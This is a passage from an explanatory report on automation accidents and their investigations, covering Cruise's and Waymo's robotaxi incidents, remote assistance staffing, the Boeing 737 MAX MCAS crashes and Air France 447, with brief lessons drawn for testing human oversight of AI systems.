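Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, but those at the meetings did not mention it. They played a video and expected the officials to see the dragging for themselves, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, maintained that the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA.

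Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to deceive them. The law firm reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but its client was Cruise, the company under investigation. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with a mere failure of communication. Quinn Emanuel's report is therefore better evidence of who knew what, and when, than of why they did not disclose it.

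The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. It recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle the criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business, so these payments did far less damage than losing the permits and the regulators' trust. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash was probably one reason among several.

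### Waymo's cars and school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car passed close to children getting off. The regulator opened an inquiry on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already.

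In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 illegal passes of its school buses by Waymo vehicles, recorded by cameras on the buses, between the start of the school year and 20 November. In one of them a student was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would suspend service at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

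Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the regulator of a defect. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no known trouble until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road, which was illegal and dangerous.

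Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. A safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and the company installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo did not decide on a formal recall until 2 December and filed it on 10 December, after every affected car had received the update.

The violations continued after Waymo told the district about a software update. The district reported five in November, but installation took until the 17th, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. The old software cannot explain why a Waymo car passed a school bus on 1 December. That bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly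 passing school buses* reported that by late January Waymo had received at least four violations since the update. An official quoted in a trade article on file with the Oregon Legislature described lending Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of its cars, and said Waymo "had another two or three violations" afterwards.

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that if the August release caused the fault, the failure undermines safety claims that rest on Waymo's long driving record, because the cars built up that record with different software. If the fault was old, he asks why Waymo had not found it sooner. Waymo's account supports the first possibility, but Atlanta's figures leave some doubt. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the city's schools recorded nine violations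 "since May 2025". The release could not explain any that came before late August, but the count does not include dates.

Waymo also claims to do better than human drivers around school buses. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, noted that people in Austin had illegally passed stopped school buses more than 10,000 times a year. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse. Because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo taxis, a fair comparison needs the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, rather than the totals. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had. Violations by human drivers and Waymo taxis would also have to be counted in the same way, and many go unrecorded when buses have no cameras.

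### The remote agent's answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students as an empty Waymo taxi approached from the opposite direction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the lane beside the taxi then passed the bus. The taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind the taxi followed. Nobody was hurt.

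In the failure described in the recall report, the software decided to proceed without any help. In this one, the car was already stationary, which was legal and safe, and it decided to move after a person gave it a wrong answer. The companies say their software can reject bad advice, but Waymo's did not reject this advice, even though its sensors had presumably detected enough of the bus to prompt the question.

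School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) stated a conclusion in its headline that the NTSB had not reached. The agency's report of 3 March 2026 was preliminary, so it gave initial facts that may change. It does not establish why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor view, an old image, too little time or a misleading screen, or may simply have made a mistake. The report also does not establish how much weight the software gave to the answer, or whether remote staff were involved in another violation two days later, when a Waymo taxi passed a bus on a special-needs route. As with the safety driver in Tempe, the person's error is the easiest part of the sequence to see, but investigators still have to find out what arrangements the company had in place around the person's role.

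NHTSA had asked Waymo about some of those arrangements almost six weeks earlier, on 3 December. Its questions covered the criteria by which remote staff could let a car pass a stopped bus, and how the company designs changes to the screens those staff use. By September 2026 the NTSB had not yet named a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would be a long time for other companies to wait before checking their own procedures.

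### Whether the recall worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. NHTSA wrote in the opening document that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the update. It will also look for the causes of these later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

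The regulator's finding shows that the update did not end the problem, but the update may still have reduced it. Waymo finished replacing the faulty release after about nine weeks of wide use, and the query came nearly a year later. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the replacement even if the weekly rate had fallen sharply. NHTSA's opening document gives neither a total nor the dates needed to calculate a rate. The January exchange with the remote agent also suggests that the incidents may have had different causes, so a correct fix for the August fault might not have prevented some of them.

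Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it or someone sees it, and police then decide to issue one. Waymo's records of every encounter with a stopped school bus would be better evidence.

Waymo's decision to keep driving while it looked for a reliable fix was separate from the quality of its software. Koopman notes that it could instead have suspended service during school-bus hours, put safety drivers back in the cars, or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. Any of these would have cost money or made the service less convenient. But Waymo already had video evidence that its cars were breaking a law that protects children, and the district had asked it to suspend service for only about eight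 hours a day.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, eleven days after the exchange on East Oltorf Street, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 a.m., she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

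Unlike the Cruise car, the taxi stayed where it was after stopping. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the taxi to the kerb. By then the girl had walked clear, so pulling over, which had injured the woman in San Francisco, did no harm. One case cannot show that Waymo's procedure would work with somebody trapped under the car, but at least a person was involved before the taxi moved.

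Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A simple calculation shows what that claim involves. It assumes constant braking at 7 m/s², the rate used for the Tempe crash, and ignores the time the brakes take to reach full force:

- Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres.
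- Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres.
- The human driver therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, which at 17 mph is a delay of 0.3 seconds.

A 0.3-second delay is plausible, since even attentive people usually react more slowly than a computer. But Waymo's comparison assumes that the human driver would have been going as fast as the taxi, and the result depends heavily on that speed. A driver who had seen the queue outside the school and slowed to 10 mph would have stopped a little under a metre short of the girl, even with the same delay, if she had appeared at the same distance.

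In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi was cautious enough, given the hour and the children nearby, and whether it kept to the speed limits. The limit where it hit the child was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A car doing 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so investigators need the taxi's speed at the end of the 15 mph zone as well as when it braked.

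NHTSA wrote that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB described a line of cars waiting at a stop sign. If parents were dropping off children from that line, a careful driver might have expected a child to step out of it.

To check Waymo's claim, an outsider would need the car's speed record and video, the moment at which its sensors could first have detected the girl, and the reaction time, braking rate and approach speed used in the model. Peer review of the model does not verify the numbers Waymo entered for this crash. The impact speed also comes from Waymo, since the NTSB's preliminary report does not give one. NHTSA has requested much of this material, but the public copy of Waymo's reply contains only the questions. The company or the regulator has apparently withheld the answers. The claim may well be right, but the public cannot yet check it, and the claim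 does not address whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly. Waymo's crash rates over millions of miles cannot show what would have happened on this street.

### Who answers the cars' questions

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 taxis, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

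Waymo's *Advice, not control* says that the company's agents respond to requests from the cars and do not monitor them continuously. This removes the tedious watching at which the safety driver in Tempe failed, but an agent can help only when the software detects that it needs help. Cruise's software wrongly classified a collision, and Waymo's wrongly calculated that its car was obstructing a bus. Neither error came from a person answering a question badly. An agent who does receive a question must understand a street in another state from what the car sends, with less context than someone in the car would have.

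Most of the comparative information comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. His office published the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Markey favours regulation, and the findings are his office's rather than a Senate committee's, but they quote the companies' own replies. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Cruise had been more open. Vogt wrote in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether remote staff handle only rare situations or routinely help with the driving.

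The companies gave the following figures for how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and agent, in milliseconds:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
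| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This matters most for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. When an agent only answers the car's questions, most of the wait is the time the agent takes to look at the scene and reply, which the delay figures leave out. A stationary car can usually wait a quarter of a second, but the scene can change while somebody is reading. The senator had asked for the time from the car's request until a person began to respond. Aurora answered only that its trucks would stay safe if nobody responded.

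Markey also criticised Waymo for letting its overseas staff work with a local driving licence instead of a US one. But the agent who answered "No" was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented that error. Knowledge of American school-bus rules could clearly matter, but the taxi's question was whether the bus's signals were active, and the answer depended more on what the agent could see than on the law.

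Training and working conditions vary, and some companies disclose more about them than others. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes them in some detail for the company's driverless trucks. Aurora's agents need a US licence and at least five years of driving history, and they train through coursework, shadowing and supervised practice. They work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks away from the desk and limits on personal devices. The company records their sessions and investigates errors. These precautions are sensible in principle, but twelve hours is a long time to stay ready for questions that may arrive rarely or in bursts.

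Bursts of requests for help are a particular problem when one person serves dozens of cars. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis stopped and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the loss of the traffic lights had confused them. Hundreds stalled, and some obstructed emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to move a stalled Waymo by hand. When remote help is not enough, the work can fall to whoever is nearest, including people who never agreed to do it and have more urgent work.

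## Investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The pilots of the two 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 were at the controls trying to save the aircraft, so inattention does not explain these crashes, though it helps explain the one in Tempe. Boeing had added a function, MCAS, that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and the first crew did not know it existed. Investigators from Indonesia, Ethiopia, the United States and France examined the crashes, and congressional staff and prosecutors obtained Boeing's internal records. Few other automation failures are so well documented, from the early design choices to the last seconds in the cockpit.

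### Why Boeing added MCAS and how it worked

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing found early in the design that they tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing responded by changing the aerodynamics and adding MCAS, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019.

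MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with electric switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. A pilot can therefore pull against a badly trimmed stabiliser, but this takes a lot of strength.

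As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS followed these rules:

- It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing, fully retracted.
- It activated when the angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them and did not compare the two.
- It moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds, and moved it back once the angle fell below the threshold.
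- Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If they did so and the angle still seemed too high, MCAS activated again after five seconds.

When a sensor stuck at a high reading, the angle never appeared to fall, so MCAS never moved the stabiliser back. A pilot who trimmed nose-up only briefly corrected little of the movement and also allowed MCAS to activate again from the new position.

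Boeing originally designed MCAS for higher speeds, but in March 2016 it extended the system to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. Slower air produces less force on the stabiliser, so the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect, and Boeing raised the maximum movement in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. One degree equals one unit on the pilots' trim scale, which runs from 0 at the nose-down end to 17. The Ethiopian aircraft was at 4.6 units when MCAS first activated, so two full activations with only a brief correction between them could have moved the stabiliser to 0.

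### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a repaired angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column vibrated from take-off until landing because the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, had been activated. The left-hand airspeed and altitude readings were also wrong, because the aircraft's computers used the angle of attack to correct them.

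Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back. After this happened several times, the captain disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The pilots then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

This crew had never heard of MCAS and still landed safely, so the failure was survivable. But the pilots needed several activations to recognise the problem, and an off-duty colleague in the cockpit helped them. The captain reported the faulty airspeed and altitude readings to an engineer, but the maintenance log did not mention the stick shaker or his use of the cut-out switches. The mechanics left the sensor in place. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation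 agency, KNKT, found that the incomplete log entry was one reason the fault was not repaired.

The next morning, 29 October, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker started again, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew trimmed it back twice. The pilots then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which happened to disable MCAS. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. They countered it each time until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The captain had handed control to the first officer shortly before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

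KNKT listed nine contributing factors. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), KNKT concluded that Boeing started the chain of events but that the disaster also needed other failures. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* similarly described a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance. A better log entry or a reading from a second sensor might have saved the aircraft, but only the sensor reading would also have protected other airlines' aircraft.

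### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling MAX pilots how to respond to repeated nose-down movement. They were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, move the stabiliser switches to "cut-out" and leave them there for the rest of the flight. This disconnects both MCAS and the pilots' electric trim, so the crew must then turn a wheel beside their seats, which moves the stabiliser through cables.

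Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019. The timeline below comes from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

| Time (UTC) | Stabiliser (units) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | 5.6 | Left sensor starts to give false readings; captain's stick shaker starts |
| 05:39:23 | 5.6 to 4.6 | Autopilot engages on the captain's third attempt and lowers the nose |
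| 05:39:56 | 4.6 | Autopilot disconnects |
| 05:40:00 | 4.6 to 2.1 | Flaps reach the up position; MCAS activates for 9 seconds |
| 05:40:14 | 2.1 to 2.3 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds |
| 05:40:22 | 2.3 at the end | MCAS activates again for about 7 seconds; captain trims nose-up for 9 |
| 05:40:38 | 2.3 | Crew probably moves the cut-out switches |
| 05:40:43 | 2.3 | MCAS activates a third time, with no effect |
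| 05:41:21 | 2.3 | Overspeed warning starts at 340 knots |
| 05:43:21 | 2.3 to 1.0 | With electric trim apparently back on, MCAS activates for 5 seconds |
| 05:43:44 | | Recorders stop |

The crew had stopped MCAS within 40 seconds of its first activation, but the stabiliser was still far out of position. The captain had to pull on the column with 80 to 110 pounds of force (roughly the weight of 36 to 50 kilograms), and he asked the first officer to pull with him. The nose dropped when only one of them pulled.

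The first officer tried the trim wheel and told the captain it was not working. The wheel was hard to turn because the air pressed on the stabiliser, and that load grows roughly with the square of speed. The aircraft was flying at 267 knots at the first activation and later reached about 370, nearly doubling the load. Pulling back on the column also loads the stabiliser and can make the wheel harder to turn, but letting go would have sent the aircraft into a dive.

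The crew may have been close to avoiding this. The captain had needed nine seconds of electric trim to undo about seven seconds of MCAS. By a rough calculation at that rate, holding the switch for about another 11 seconds before using the cut-out would have returned the stabiliser to 4.6 units. The FAA directive said that pilots could first use electric trim to relieve the forces, but did not require it.

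About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim. This suggests that the crew had used the cut-out switches to turn the electric trim back on, contrary to the directive, after hand trimming failed. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time. All 157 people on board died.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major hazard should be rare and might increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. The rating determined how strict the requirements were for equipment, procedures and training, and a higher one would have made it much harder to justify relying on one sensor.

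The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it with the column, trim away the force at once and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing then tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column forces and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the stick shaker did not activate, and the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude displays did not disagree. Boeing repeated the assessment after extending MCAS to low speeds in 2016 and kept the same rating.

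The test therefore measured responses to a much clearer problem than the real crews faced. A runaway stabiliser usually keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed, then started again five seconds later. The NTSB found that pilots' responses on both accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight that landed safely, did not match Boeing's assumptions. Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, said in an NTSB statement that the FAA had shared those assumptions. The board asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots and to make manufacturers consider all the alerts that a failure might trigger.

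Boeing also had a warning from its own tests. FAA guidance allowed it to assume that a pilot would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). There was little reason to expect airline crews to be faster than a test pilot. Although one pilot in one session on an early version does not establish how long most pilots would take, the result was reason to run more tests before giving MCAS greater authority.

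### Simulator training, the manual and the FAA

Boeing marketed the MAX as an update that would need little extra pilot training. Simulator sessions cost airlines money and take pilots away from scheduled flights, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required them. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The House committee's staff found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees warned that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification and training work. The employees proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system.

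In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. That same month, Mark Forkner, its chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff responsible for training agreed because they believed MCAS activated only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed.

The manual needed to describe MCAS, although it was reasonable to want a short one because pilots cannot learn every line of an aircraft's software and already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Pilots had to recognise the problem before they could choose that procedure. Without a description of MCAS, they could not have known that the stabiliser movement would return after five seconds or that extending the flaps would stop it.

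The FAA might have caught these problems, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, selected employees of a manufacturer check the design on the FAA's behalf. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. However, these employees depend on the company for pay and promotion. According to the House committee's staff, several of them knew about the ten-second test result but did not report it to the FAA.

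The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion about the regulator. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that the certification documents did not assess MCAS as one complete function. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

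Majority staff wrote the House report for the committee's Democratic chairs, and its language is harsher than the technical panel's. *After 18-Month Investigation* (2020), a statement by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes the report's criticism of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". AirInsight (2020), an aviation trade publication, highlighted its finding that Boeing had dismissed or poorly addressed employees' concerns about MCAS. Politicians chose the investigation's targets, but the main findings rest on Boeing's own documents and agree with the technical panel's.

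### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

The Ethiopian investigators concluded that the probable cause was MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down. All ten of their contributing factors concerned MCAS or Boeing, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* (2023). The US and French boards accepted that MCAS had contributed but objected that the report contained too little about the pilots. Under Annex 13, a country that takes part in an investigation can ask for its disagreements to appear with the final report. The NTSB (2022) published its comments itself after Ethiopia left them out.

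France's accident investigation board, the BEA, gave the more detailed criticism in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. When the stick shaker starts, pilots should respond from memory by holding the column firmly, disconnecting the autopilot and automatic throttle, and lowering the nose. The crew only lowered the nose. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and neither pilot mentioned the messages that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The engines stayed at take-off power even after the overspeed warning, and the high speed made the column and trim wheel harder to move.

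The BEA also faulted the captain because he trimmed for only two seconds after the first MCAS activation. Pilots in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed. The first officer had only about 300 hours of flying experience, and the BEA thought he was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. Ethiopian Airlines had distributed the information about MCAS through Logipad, an app that could not check whether pilots had understood it.

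Evidence in the Ethiopian report makes some of these errors easier to understand. Because of the false sensor reading, the autopilot lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed that was far too high. The false reading also prevented the automatic throttle from changing to its normal climb mode, and the only sign of this was that the display still read "ARM". The crew should have noticed that the aircraft was flying too fast and then reduced power, but the same failure had left the engines at high power and was producing several other warnings. The crew did use the cut-out switches, as the FAA directive required.

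The boards also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The BEA said a bird or other object had probably knocked off its vane. It based this on tests and modelling by the sensor's manufacturer, which had an interest in the answer. The Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault. The dispute has little bearing on MCAS, which should have been able to cope with either failure.

AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) called the split among safety authorities rare. National interests may have played some part, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the NTSB represented the country where Boeing built the aircraft. But the NTSB had already severely criticised Boeing's assumptions, and the French comments are unlikely to have been meant to protect Boeing, because France is home to its main competitor, Airbus.

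The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures available at the time. The flight data support this, and another crew did recover on the earlier Lion Air flight. Following the checklist for unreliable airspeed might also have led the pilots to leave the flaps out for longer, which would have delayed MCAS. But Boeing needed to know how ordinary crews were likely to respond, and it could not learn this from its tests. The Ethiopian report should have examined the pilots' actions more fully, because airlines can use those findings to improve training. Those actions do not weaken the case against a design that required a quick and correct response to a confusing failure.

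### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading it about MCAS. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid penalties and compensation and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. They also charged Forkner, the only person prosecuted over the MAX, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

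In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, after a change of administration, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea and asked him to dismiss the case, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

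Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, and add $444.5 million to a fund for the victims' families, or about $1.3 million for each person killed (Reuters, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Judge O'Connor said the deal did not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe, but he ruled in November 2025 that he had no authority to block it.

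Some of the families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had failed to consult them properly. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 other families supported the deal. The court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 and in May refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, wrote in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late.

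Boeing has therefore not been convicted over the crashes, and no jury has weighed the evidence against the company. In 2022 O'Connor accepted that the passengers were victims of the alleged fraud, reasoning that an honest account of MCAS would have led to training that prevented the crashes. This is plausible for the Lion Air crash, because the pilots knew nothing about MCAS. It is less certain for the Ethiopian crash, which happened after the FAA directive, although simulator practice would probably have prepared that crew better than a bulletin on an app.

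### What MCAS can show about AI

MCAS followed fixed rules, so Boeing could later change them to make the system compare readings from both sensors. With a neural network, engineers often cannot trace an error to one rule or be sure that they have corrected it everywhere.

The case is more useful as evidence about safety reviews. Boeing greatly increased what MCAS could do, while the FAA staff deciding on pilot training still relied on a description of the earlier version. An AI company could make the same mistake by retraining a model or giving it new tools after outsiders have tested it. The change could also be harder to spot, because a model's new abilities may not appear in its specifications as clearly as MCAS's increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

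A company that relies on a person to correct an AI system can repeat the mistake Boeing made in its simulator test. If the testers tell that person which error to expect and remove the other alarms, they will probably overestimate how well the person can correct the system. A fair test would use people with ordinary training, give them only the information they would normally have, and include the confusing symptoms of a real failure.

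## Investigations of crashes after cockpit automation disconnected or changed mode

The 737 MAX pilots were flying by hand when MCAS moved the stabiliser. In three earlier crashes, the crew were relying on automation for part of the flying when it stopped doing that part. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 after its autopilot disconnected at night, leaving two copilots in control. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, in February 2009, and Asiana Airlines flight 214, in July 2013, the automatic throttle was no longer maintaining the aircraft's speed, and the pilots noticed too late. This is called mode confusion, a mismatch between what operators think the automation is doing and what it is actually doing.

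### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. At about 2 a.m. UTC on 1 June the captain went to rest. The copilot flying from the right-hand seat was 32 and had 807 hours on the A330 and its sister model. Ten minutes later, at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air.

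The computers calculate airspeed from the difference between the pressure in the pitot tube and the pressure of the still air outside. Ice in the tube reduces this difference, so the displayed speed drops sharply even though the aircraft has not slowed. In an example from the BEA's *Final Report* (2012), an A330 flying at 272 knots displays a speed of 97 knots. The altitude reading also drops by about 300 feet. The ice usually clears within a minute or two.

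An A330 has three separate systems for measuring airspeed, each with its own probe, and its flight computers normally use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the others, the computers discard it. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch to a reduced set of flight-control rules called alternate law, which removes the protection against a stall and leaves only a warning. Having three probes protects against the failure of a single probe, but ice can block several at once.

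| Time (UTC) | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 | Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect; right-hand copilot takes control and pulls the nose up; stall warning sounds briefly twice |
| 2:10:16 | Climbing | Other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | About 37,000 | Left-hand speed display recovers, at 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | Climbing | Continuous stall warning starts; flying copilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
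| About 2:11:10 | 38,000 | Speed displays agree again; aircraft reaches its highest point |
| 2:11:42 | 35,000 | Captain returns; stall warning stops seconds later |
| About 2:12:17 | Falling | Flying copilot lowers the nose; stall warning returns |
| 2:14:28 | Sea level | Recordings stop |

The copilot had little room for error at that height. In cruise, the A330's angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the stall warning threshold. Each extra degree corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots, so the aircraft could lose roughly 40 knots before reaching the threshold. After 31 seconds it had lost about 50 knots. The continuous warning came a little later, partly because the copilot had briefly lowered the nose and partly because the threshold rises as the aircraft slows.

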